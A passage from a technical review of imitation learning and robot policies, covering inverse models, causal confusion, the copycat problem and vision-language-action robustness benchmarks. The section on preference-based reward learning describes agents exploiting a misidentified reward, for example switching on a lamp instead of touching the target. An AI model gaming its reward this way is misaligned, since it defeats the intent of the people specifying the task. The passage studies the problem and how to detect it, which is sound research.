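
Looking several steps ahead did much better than looking one step ahead only when the data came from experts, and on that data, predicting the action from the current image alone did about as well as looking several steps ahead. ACRO's advantage is that it never failed badly. The researchers suggest that a longer horizon helps only if the policy is good enough to preserve information over time.

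ACRO also doesn't give the network k, the number of steps between the two images. The noise term in Bayes' rule cancels only if k is known. Without k, a television clip that plays in order can help the network infer k and predict the action better, so training can reward the encoder for keeping information about the clip. Supplying k removes this incentive, but it lowered the expert score from 526 to 302 in the ACRO tests.

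### Uncontrollable is not the same as irrelevant

Inverse models learn to represent what the agent controls and what affects its control. In driving, this includes a closed barrier, because it stops the car even if the driver can't open it. The car moves the same way whether a traffic light is red or green, so representing the light doesn't help a model trained on random driving predict the driver's actions.

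Suppose driving through a green light earns 1, driving through a red light earns −10, waiting earns 0, and each color is equally likely. A driver who sees the light can average 0.5 per junction, but one who can't see it would average −4.5 by driving and does best by always waiting. The same problem affects the robot arm if an operator chooses where to put the target disc, because random arm movements carry no information about its position.

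Conversely, an inverse model keeps the state of a lamp that the robot can switch on, even if the lamp never affects the reward, because that state shows whether the robot pressed the switch. Each such lamp doubles the number of controllable states. With ten lamps, the nine-position arm and the lamps together have 9 × 2¹⁰ = 9,216 states, more than the 9,000 combinations of arm position and television frame that the method was meant to avoid.

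Reward prediction solves the first problem but not the second:

| Feature | Affected by actions? | Needed for reward? | Inverse model with random actions | Effect of adding reward prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm position | Yes | Yes | Keeps it | Another reason to keep it |
| Traffic light or target disc | No | Yes | Can drop it | A reason to keep it |
| Lamp | Yes | No | Keeps it | Doesn't remove it |
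| Television | No | No | Can drop it | Usually none |

Without the light, the best prediction of the reward for driving on is −4.5, with a squared error of 5.5² = 30.25. Encoding the light reduces the error to zero. Predicting immediate reward isn't enough to make the encoder keep a countdown that shows when the light will change, so the encoder also needs self-prediction to keep information about future rewards. The encoder still keeps the lamp because the inverse loss requires it. Removing the lamp means dropping that loss or limiting the encoder's capacity so tightly that features unrelated to reward no longer fit.

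Reward prediction can also make the encoder represent the television again if the clip restarts with every episode, because the frame number then predicts reward. Combining reward prediction with the inverse loss reduces this risk. The inverse loss already makes the encoder keep the arm's position, and once the encoder also represents the disc's position, the frame adds nothing to the reward prediction. Until then, the frame can still help predict reward.

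Training on recordings of a skilled driver is another way to make the encoder keep the traffic light. Islam and colleagues point out that an encoder must capture whatever influences the recorded policy's actions, and a careful driver responds to the light. But such recordings break the assumption that made the noise cancel, and the encoder will also keep a television if the recorded policy responded to it.

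Efroni and colleagues avoid the conflict by using the filter only for exploration. If the reward depends on the noise state, PPE's paths still reach every controllable state, and a second algorithm can learn from the complete images collected along those paths. The agent can then respond to a traffic light that PPE filtered out, and the amount of experience needed still grows with the number of controllable states. This is safer than training a policy on a frozen encoder that may have discarded the traffic light.

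Before freezing the encoder, a designer should train a small classifier to predict the target disc's position from the encoder's output. If the classifier does no better than chance on new images, but one trained on the raw images succeeds, the encoder has probably discarded the target.

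## Causal confusion when a policy copies demonstrations

The inverse models of the last section predict which action led from one image to another. Behavioral cloning predicts what an expert will do next from what the expert sees, and uses the prediction as its policy. It needs recordings but no reward. Given N recorded observations oᵢ and actions aᵢ, training minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ), aᵢ ),

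where ℓ is usually the squared error for continuous actions and cross-entropy for discrete ones. This loss treats anything that accompanies the expert's action as equally good evidence, whether or not the expert responded to it. Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate causal confusion with two driving policies. One is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both have a low training error, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

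Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains ten stops of ten frames each, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that copies the light is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, making it 98% accurate. A policy that brakes for pedestrians but sometimes misjudges their distance might be 95% accurate, so training favors copying the light. On the road, the light is off when the car sets out, so the copying policy never brakes and the light never comes on.

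Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal this, because the light is just as informative there. De Haan and colleagues cite a study by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained two policies in the video game GTA V and gave one of them the car's past positions as an extra input. That policy predicted held-out actions better, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 for the other (lower is better). But it drove worse, covering a distance of 145 compared with 269 and needing 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3. Better prediction with worse driving is typical of causal confusion, though it doesn't show which feature is responsible.

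### Why recordings can't identify the cause

De Haan and colleagues describe an observation as a list of factors, such as the distance to a pedestrian and the state of the brake light. In their causal graph, only the factors that influence the expert's action have arrows leading to it. The previous observation and action influence every current factor, which is why the brake light correlates with braking. When the imitator drives, its own actions replace the expert's, which changes this correlation but not the pedestrian's effect on what the expert would do.

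A standard test for causes in recorded data checks whether a factor still carries information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They added the previous action to the observation. The two true causes, position and velocity, carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the previous action carried 0.654. Given the past, these values fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, which would suggest that none of the three is a cause. Because the car moves deterministically, the past already determines its position and velocity, so they can add no information, and finding the causes requires intervention.

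### Searching by acting or by asking

Their remedy starts with a single network that learns to act on any subset of the factors. For each training example, it draws a list G of zeros and ones, hides the factors marked 0, and predicts the action from the rest:

π_G(X) = f( X ⊙ G, G ).

With 30 factors there are about a billion subsets, too many to train or test separately.

The search gives each factor a weight and assumes that the weights are additive. In the version that acts in the environment, the algorithm picks a subset of factors, drives for one episode with it, and records the return. It then refits the weights by linear regression and favors subsets with high predicted returns. Suppose the return is 90 with the pedestrian alone, 30 with the pedestrian and the light, 10 with the light alone, and 20 with neither. Including the pedestrian raises the average return from 15 to 60, for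 a weight of 45. Including the light lowers the average from 55 to 20, for a weight of −35, so the search keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

The other version collects situations in which policies using different subsets disagree most, such as a pedestrian ahead while the light is off, and has the expert say what they would do in each. It then selects the subset that best predicts the expert's answers.

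De Haan and colleagues tested both versions on MountainCar, a one-legged simulated hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the previous action to the measurements in the first two tasks and showed it as a number on the screen in the Atari games. The demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning. All the cloned policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the policies that saw the number had a lower error than those that didn't, but scored fewer points.

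A search that acted in the environment found the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. GAIL, which trains an imitator until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. For the Atari games, an image encoder compressed each frame into 30 or 50 factors, which by itself lowered scores. In Pong and UpNDown, the search still matched a policy that used the same encoder on frames without the number. In Enduro, it improved on the confused policy. When the researchers replaced the factors the search had rejected in Pong with random values, the number changed while the ball and paddles stayed in place.

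Expert queries also worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in Atari, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well. Both versions need factors that separate causes from everything else. When the researchers applied a random rotation to mix MountainCar's three measurements, the return after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165.

De Haan and colleagues caution that they validated the remedy only "in somewhat simpler synthetic settings" meant to mimic real ones. They added a single nuisance factor that was easy to separate from the rest. Acting in the environment also requires a measure of success and a place where bad policies can safely fail, which a self-driving car on a public road doesn't have.

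### The copycat problem

Even without a brake light in view, a policy can usually infer the expert's previous action from two consecutive frames. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts every action in the recording correctly except the one that starts the car moving, so when it controls the car, it stays stopped after the light changes.

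They call this the copycat problem, and expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and past frames reveal its earlier actions. To measure it, they trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In Hopper, the squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for a clone that saw two frames, so the clone's actions were far easier to predict from its earlier ones. The same was true in all six of their simulated tasks. In the cheetah task, some clones never started moving.

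The obvious remedy is to remove the previous action from the encoder's output. But if the current action is nearly always the same as the previous one, this also removes most of what the policy needs. Wen and colleagues therefore remove only the information about the previous action that the current one doesn't share. An adversary D receives the current action aₜ along with the encoding e, and tries to predict the previous action. The encoder E and the policy network F train to minimize

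L( F(e), aₜ ) + λ KL( p(e) ‖ N(0, I) ) − α L( D(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁ ),

while D trains to make its own error small. The encoding e is a random sample with mean μ. The middle term limits how much information it can carry, and the last rewards the encoder when the adversary fails. Since the adversary already knows aₜ, hiding aₜ from it gains the encoder nothing.

In the tests, the policy observed joint positions but not velocities, so a single frame was not enough to act well. The table shows average returns over five training runs.

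| Task | Clone, one frame | Clone, two frames | Full remedy, two frames | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The second frame helped in five tasks, so a copycat can still be better than a policy without the history. Training with the adversary alone, without the limit on information, raised the Hopper return from 293 to 683, although the policy's error on held-out demonstrations was more than ten times the plain clone's. But in HalfCheetah, limiting the information without an adversary worked as well as the full method, so not all of the improvement comes from targeting the previous action. Wen and colleagues report that the gains with images were not yet significant.

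### Too much dependence on the past, or too little?

Torne and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that recent diffusion policies often have the opposite problem and depend too little on past actions. A diffusion policy generates a sequence of actions by starting with random noise and refining it step by step. They improved these policies by training them to predict past actions as well as future ones. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, discourage the encoding from carrying much information about past actions.

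Both findings can be true, because a policy can depend on the past either more or less than the expert does, and both are errors. In Wen and colleagues' measurements, their remedy made the policy's actions harder to predict from the past in every task, and in two tasks it made them harder to predict than the expert's. In Walker2d, the prediction error was 0.025 for the expert, 0.005 for the plain clone and 0.031 for the remedied policy. Reacher showed the same pattern.

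Differences between the policies may explain why they err in different directions. Wen and colleagues' policies predict one action at a time, while diffusion policies usually predict several. If a driver switches from brake to throttle once in a 200-step recording, a policy that repeats the last action is wrong at only one step. If the policy has to predict 16 actions at once, repeating the last one gets part of the sequence wrong from 16 different starting points, so copying helps less. Human demonstrators may also pause, or choose one of two ways around an obstacle, and a policy then needs its history to act consistently.

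One could test this explanation by training both kinds of policy on the same recordings, once with single actions and once with sequences of 16, and comparing how predictable each policy's actions are from its past actions with how predictable the expert's are. A designer can use the same measurement to choose a remedy. If the policy is more predictable than the expert, removing information about past actions may help. If it is less predictable, past-action prediction is the better choice.

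### Is the trouble a wrong causal model?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. They argue that the gap between held-out error and actual performance is ordinary covariate shift, in which the policy receives different inputs in use than in training. Feedback makes the shift worse because each action changes the next input. On this view, the brake light is a feature that predicts well in the recordings but shifts strongly on the road. They propose correcting for the shift with a simulator, without more demonstrations from the expert. They also found that plain cloning did very well on common benchmarks, and concluded that these are too easy to show the problem.

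Some of de Haan and colleagues' results support this view. GAIL did about equally well with and without the previous action in its input. DAgger, which collects the expert's choice of action in situations the imitator has reached, also overcame the confusion with the previous action still in the input, although it needed hundreds of expert queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. But this evidence is ambiguous, because DAgger adds examples where the light is off and the expert would brake, which both cover new situations and break the misleading correlation.

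An experiment that separates the two would change one of these at a time. All policies get the same number of frames:

1. The first policy trains on the original recordings plus more ordinary driving, as a baseline.

2. The second trains on the same driving as the first, but with the brake light edited to be on or off at random. This breaks the correlation without adding new situations.

3. For the third, the extra driving starts from situations where an imitator got into trouble, and the light still follows the expert's braking. This adds new situations but keeps the correlation.

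If only the second policy drives well, reliance on the light was the problem. If only the third drives well, the policy mainly lacked experience of unfamiliar situations, and finding the right causal graph would not have helped much. Spencer and colleagues could still describe both outcomes as covariate shift, because the light's relation to the road also shifts. But a designer would learn from the experiment which shift to fix, which matters more in practice than the name. The designer can also flip the light in otherwise unchanged frames and check whether each policy changes its action.

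### Dropping whole objects and following the expert's eyes

The remaining remedies work without trial-and-error search. OREO (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) needs only the recorded demonstrations. A pretrained encoder assigns each region of the image one of a limited set of codes, and regions of the same object tend to share codes. During training, OREO picks codes at random and hides every region that has them, so a whole object can disappear at once. Ordinary dropout hides scattered values, so it may leave a number on the screen readable. However, OREO doesn't identify which objects matter. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out that making a policy attend to several objects reduces its reliance on a nuisance factor but doesn't eliminate that reliance.

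Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, add the expert's gaze. An eye tracker records where a player looks, and the method turns these points into a mask g that is bright where the player looks now, or looked shortly before or after. The loss is

L_BC + λ ‖ φ(ψ(o)) − g ‖²,

where L_BC is the cloning loss, ψ is the image encoder and φ turns the strength of its activations into a map of the image. Training thus strengthens activations where the player looked and weakens them elsewhere. The finished policy needs no eye tracker.

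They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained eight policies for each combination of game and method. The table shows the average improvement over behavioral cloning in the ordinary games and in versions that display the previous action on screen. GMD is an older method that uses gaze to decide which activations to drop.

| Method | Ordinary games | Previous action shown |
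|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO with GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GMD with GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |

Gaze helps more when there is a planted cue to ignore. In the ordinary games, OREO did as well on average without gaze data. The percentages also overstate the recovery, because they are measured against cloning scores that the cue had lowered. In Demon Attack, cloning's score fell from 734 to 263 when the number appeared, and GABRIL raised it only to 437. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the number on screen scored below plain cloning without it.

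In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved behavior cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unseen ones. This evidence is weaker because Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one model per method and chose ten tasks with a high potential for causal confusion. The method also assumes that experts don't look at irrelevant objects, but drivers glance at the dashboard. The researchers state that GABRIL isn't designed for the copycat problem.

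### Setting the starting state

Pfrommer and colleagues identify the factors an expert responds to by using the start of an episode, the one moment when past events can't confound the data. An experimenter can often set this initial state at random, for example by placing the pedestrian at a random distance. If the expert responds to an observed factor, some part of the initial state should correlate with both the factor and the expert's next few actions. The algorithm masks every factor that fails this test. The pedestrian's image passes, but the brake light fails because its first reading doesn't depend on the state the experimenter set.

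They prove that, given enough recordings, the algorithm won't mask a factor the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert follows the same rule at every time step and attends only to factors that carry information about the state. It doesn't guarantee that the algorithm masks every nuisance factor. For instance, a shadow that moves with the pedestrian would pass the algorithm's test even if the expert ignored it.

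The researchers tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart and on reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. A colored square or a moving dot in the corner of the image revealed the previous action. Over five runs, the masked policies did much better than plain cloning in both tasks. They came close to policies that saw images with that corner covered by hand, but a gap remained in the reaching task, probably because the encoder didn't fully separate the dot from the arm. The method needs no reward or expert queries, but it requires knowing and controlling the true starting state of each episode.

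### Asking people what matters

In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person teaching a robot arm sticks small printed markers on important objects before the demonstration and names relevant objects aloud during it. Part of the encoder's output has to match the markers' positions. The rest comes from images in which everything except the marked and named objects is blacked out. A second encoder then learns to produce the same output from the complete image, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone.

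In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a red block that the demonstrations showed only on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded with the block in the center, while every baseline succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of this lead may come from additional data, because CIVIL also trained on images of randomly arranged scenes with the block's position labeled. Its encoder had therefore probably seen the block in the center.

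A study with ten users accounted for the time the extra input takes. Each user had five minutes to teach a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, and gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech or 11 without. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes of pooled data. CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests and cloning in about 40%. Each figure comes from 27 trials, so even if the trials were independent, the true difference could be from about 13 to 61 percentage points. The cup always started in the same place, yet cloning failed to pick it up in 48% of tests and CIVIL in 15%. CIVIL may therefore have improved the robot's precision as well as its choice of what to attend to.

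The choice between these remedies depends largely on what the designer can obtain.

| Remedy | Needed beyond recorded observations and actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search over subsets | Returns from trial episodes, or an expert to query | Factors must be separable |
| Adversary of Wen and colleagues | Knowledge that the previous action is the nuisance | No significant gain with images yet |
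| OREO | Nothing | Doesn't know which objects matter |
| Initial-state interventions | Known, controllable starting states | Factors must be separable |
| GABRIL | Eye tracking during demonstrations | Not designed for copying over time |
| CIVIL | Markers and spoken descriptions | Anything the person forgets may be lost |

### Confusion in a learned reward

People can also teach an agent by comparing pairs of its behaviors. A reward model r̂ then learns to give the preferred behavior the higher total. In the usual form, the probability that a person prefers behavior A to B is

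exp( Σ r̂(A) ) / [ exp( Σ r̂(A) ) + exp( Σ r̂(B) ) ],

and an agent trains to maximize r̂. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that such models can predict held-out comparisons almost perfectly and still produce bad agents. Irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the state all made the problem worse.

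Suppose people compare videos of a robot arm and prefer those in which it touches the target disc. If a lamp on the table happens to be on in most of the preferred videos, the reward model may assign higher reward when the lamp is on. It will still predict new comparisons well if they come from the same set of videos. But an agent that maximizes this reward may learn to switch on the lamp and ignore the disc.

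Optimization makes this mistake worse by steering the agent toward it. Tien and colleagues observed that training on a wrong reward pushed agents into situations absent from the reward model's training data, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward was low. A designer should therefore test the reward model again after the agent has trained on it. People can compare the new agent's behavior with the earlier videos. If they prefer the earlier videos but the model gives the new behavior a higher reward, the model has learned the wrong reward. Adding these comparisons to the training data gives the model examples in which the lamp is on and the disc is untouched.

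## Testing and improving robot manipulation policies

Most policies that control robot arms from camera images learn by imitation, so they are prone to the causal confusion described in the last section. A policy may rely on the tablecloth, the camera angle or the place where a cup usually stands.

### How these policies learn

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text. Developers train it to copy actions from recordings of many robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they care about. The resulting policy receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs a short sequence of actions. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task.

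Pretraining may not be enough to make these policies robust, although many researchers expected it to be. The pretrained part was trained on images of cups in many rooms, from many angles and in all kinds of light, so it should still recognize a cup on a new table. But Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* that features that describe images well can also contain the viewpoint and background. If a background and an action occur together in the robot data, fine-tuning can link them.

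Kachaev and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the policy's visual features aligned with pretrained ones during fine-tuning. This could help a policy that has become worse at recognizing objects, but it is less clear whether it would help one that recognizes the viewpoint correctly and responds to it incorrectly.

### Which visual change hurts most?

In 2023, Xie and colleagues measured how changes in objects, scenes and distractors affect imitation policies. The Colosseum (2024) automated the testing of policies in simulation under changes to layout, background, lighting and camera. Newer tests mostly build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many vision-language-action models succeed more than 90% of the time.

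In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies by changing seven factors one at a time. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of five of the policies under the visual and layout changes. The last row is calculated from the results of all ten policies.

| Policy | Original | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
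| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| Average drop in points, all ten | | 62 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

Moving the camera lowered performance the most. Starting the robot arm in a different pose was the only other change that came close, with an average drop of 60 points. Some of the camera changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call their changes "modest". They moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turned it by 2° to 10°. The ranking therefore partly reflects how far they moved the camera, as in the tests of simulated control.

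Adding a wrist camera raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under camera changes from 16.8% to 59.7%, partly because the test moved only the fixed camera that watches the scene, so the wrist view stayed familiar. Three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials when the fixed camera's image was blacked out, but almost never when both images were.

Fei and colleagues also tested changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials per test. The combined loss was consistently larger than expected from the separate losses, as Stone and colleagues found for agents trained with several distractions.

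Adding reinforcement learning to imitation did not help by itself. RIPT-VLA, which was trained this way, averaged 68.4% on the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Scores have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, 2.1 points above π0.5 (the successor to π0), for a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. The policy reached 94.1% with new backgrounds, but large viewpoint changes remained a weakness.

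### Clutter, moved objects and ignored instructions

The layout column combines two different changes. Five of the ten policies lost little when Fei and colleagues only added irrelevant objects, but performance dropped sharply when they moved the target object. The policies seem to have learned the target's usual position instead of locating it visually. This failure isn't sensitivity to a distractor, because the target's position is part of the task state.

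In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness. They point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with tiny shifts in the objects' positions, so a policy can do well by repeating memorized movements. When they moved the target by more than 0.2 simulator units, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. π0.5 did not fail completely until about 0.4.

In one demonstration, Zhou and colleagues asked a policy to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the empty space, and when they replaced the instruction with random letters, it still picked up the bottle. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often each behavior occurred. Their main result, a fall from over 90% to 0%, applies only to some changes, mainly moved objects and altered tasks. Results for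 new object colors, reworded instructions and new surroundings varied between policies.

Fei and colleagues tested the effect of instructions more systematically. On one group of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with an empty instruction as with the original one, so the image alone must have been enough to identify the task. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object. A policy that still succeeds when its instructions are reworded may therefore not be using them.

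An average LIBERO-PRO score can also hide which problem a policy has. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), for example, averages results for altered objects, positions, wording and tasks, but not for altered surroundings, so its average doesn't directly test how the policy handles a new background.

### How a dataset ties the task to the scene

Large robot datasets can teach a policy to ignore instructions, even when the instructions in them are varied. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced this to how researchers assemble the datasets. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used dataset, has over a million episodes from many laboratories. Each laboratory contributed its own tasks, recorded with its own cameras in its own rooms. Of the 182,158 tasks in the selection that Xing and colleagues studied, only 165 appeared in more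 than one sub-dataset.

As a result, the scene reveals which sub-dataset an image comes from, and the sub-dataset narrows down the task. In one simulated test, three policies trained on this collection were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently tried instead to pick up a can of Coke, a task from another.

Xing and colleagues measure the connection between the task u and an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint, with normalized mutual information:

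Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / ( H(u) + H(v) ).

H(u) is the entropy of the task in bits, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed on average to identify it. I(u, v) is the number of bits that the viewpoint reveals about the task. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets share no tasks and no viewpoints, and viewpoint and task are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals exactly one bit, namely which sub-dataset the image comes from, and the formula becomes

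Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies of task and viewpoint within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, all four entropies are 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals one bit, but identifying one of eight tasks takes three. The policy has to get the other two from the instruction or the objects.

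They also give a formula for overlapping sub-datasets, which implies that the connection disappears once every task and viewpoint occurs in both. This can't be right as stated. Suppose the left camera and task 1 each appear in 99% of episodes in one sub-dataset and 1% in the other, independently of each other within each sub-dataset. Every task and viewpoint then occurs in both, yet you can still guess the task from the camera correctly 98% of the time. A few shared examples may therefore not be enough to remove the connection, and the proportions matter.

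Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed from the left, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all filmed from the right. Both bags were always on the table. The researchers then swapped the camera views and scored each trial 1 if the arm clearly performed the task paired with that view in training, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The average score, which they call the shortcut degree, was 0.6, and the arm succeeded in only 20% of trials.

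Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides, reduced the shortcut degree to 0 and raised success to 75%. The new data never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left, but each camera now appeared with two tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction to choose between them. Generating artificial images from the other camera's position also helped, giving a shortcut degree of 0.15 and 55% success. These percentages are imprecise because the test used only ten trials per condition.

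More visual variety in training can lower a policy's success if each variation is tied to a single task. In LIBERO, the researchers raised the number of training viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller VLA, then fell to zero in the swapped tests.

### Which cue, which object and which moment

A policy can also perform a task correctly until a similar object appears. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this with ACT, a smaller imitation policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task. The simulated arm had to pick up an object and place it in a container. In ordinary scenes, it succeeded at least 98.5% of the time.

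The researchers added objects and containers that resembled the right ones in color or shape, and measured each stage separately. With three extra objects of the target's color, the arm picked up the target in only 39.2% of trials. But when it did, it lifted the target 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. The overall success rate was therefore about

0.392 × 0.938 × 0.955 = 35%,

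and nearly all of the loss came from the first stage. Two extra containers of the right shape had the opposite effect. The arm still picked up the target 97.5% of the time, but placed it correctly in only 33.9% of the trials in which it had picked up and lifted it.

This policy was therefore misled by the color of objects when picking and by the shape of containers when placing. Chavan and colleagues caution that this pattern may be specific to the objects they used. The arm could still pick and place but did so with the wrong things, much like the agents with wrong goals discussed earlier. Clutter is much more dangerous when it looks like the target, which also explains why it seemed fairly harmless in LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that adds objects at random from 416 categories.

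When both extra objects and extra containers were present, success fell to 14.0% on the harder task, in which the container's position varied. Pasting artificial distractors into the training images raised it to 64.0%. Success reached 88.5% when the method also trained the policy to attend to the object relevant at each stage and gave it a cropped image of that object, although the cropped image provides information that the other policies lacked.

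Chavan and colleagues then compared the policies' internal activations with and without competitors. The policy trained only with pasted competitors reacted least to them, but its activations distinguished the container's position less clearly. It placed the object correctly in 66.3% of the trials in which it had lifted it, compared with 100% for the fuller remedy. Ignoring distractors is therefore not enough if the policy also encodes the positions of relevant objects less clearly.

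### Remedies and their measured gains

BYOVLA, by Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), edits the camera image while the robot works, before the image reaches the policy. The policy needs no new training, so the method suits users who can't retrain theirs. It can remove something the task needs, as the masks used in simulated control can, and it can't correct for a moved camera.

**Collecting more varied data.** Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 recordings of successful runs in varied scenes. It succeeded 92.8% of the time under camera changes, compared with 55.6% for a version trained on all the original LIBERO tasks. The average over all seven factors rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, but success with a different starting pose of the arm rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated process produced the training and test scenes, so the gains may be smaller for kinds of change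 missing from the training data.

**Predicting future latents.** DILL, the method of Kim and colleagues, separates what happens in a video from how it looks. It has four steps:

1. Alter each training clip in several ways, for example with a new viewpoint, background or blur.

2. Train a task encoder to give the same clip similar vectors under different alterations, and different clips dissimilar vectors.

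3. Train a second encoder to do the reverse, so that its vectors describe the alteration and not the events. An extra loss discourages the two encoders from storing the same information.

4. Train the policy to predict the task vector of the next few images and to choose its actions from this prediction, together with a description of the present that carries as little as possible about appearance.

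Kim and colleagues tested it in LIBERO by filming one group of tasks from the left and another from the right, then swapping the viewpoints. The table shows percentages.

| Version | Success, original viewpoints | Success, swapped viewpoints | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 68 | 0 | 73 |
| Plain imitation with altered images | 82 | 2 | 69 |
| Predicting ordinary video features | 76 | 0 | 65 |
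| DILL without prediction | 50 | 62 | 3 |
| DILL | 66 | 58 | 5 |

Separating events from appearance removed the shortcut, while altered images alone and predicting the future did not. DILL worked about as well with swapped viewpoints when it made no prediction, and prediction mainly restored some of the success with the original viewpoints. Tests on a real arm gave similar results. When the researchers swapped the pairing of target color and viewpoint, plain imitation followed the instruction successfully in 29.7% of trials, DILL in 80.2%, and a version that used the present instead of the future in 83.3%.

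On LIBERO-Plus, DILL averaged 69.1% over camera, lighting, background and noise changes. The best competitor without a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT, averaged 57.7%, although it did better than DILL with new backgrounds and lighting. In Fei and colleagues' results, OpenVLA-OFT with its wrist camera averages about 79% on the same four factors. A second camera may therefore be a simpler first step for someone with a real robot, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the policy from inferring the task from the scene.

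**Adding distractors during reinforcement learning.** Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, improved a VLA by letting it practice inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would show after each action. A vision-language model watches the imagined video and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy makes eight attempts from the same starting image, and each attempt k gets the score

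Aₖ = (rₖ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, they score about 1.6 and the others about −0.5, so training makes the successful actions more likely.

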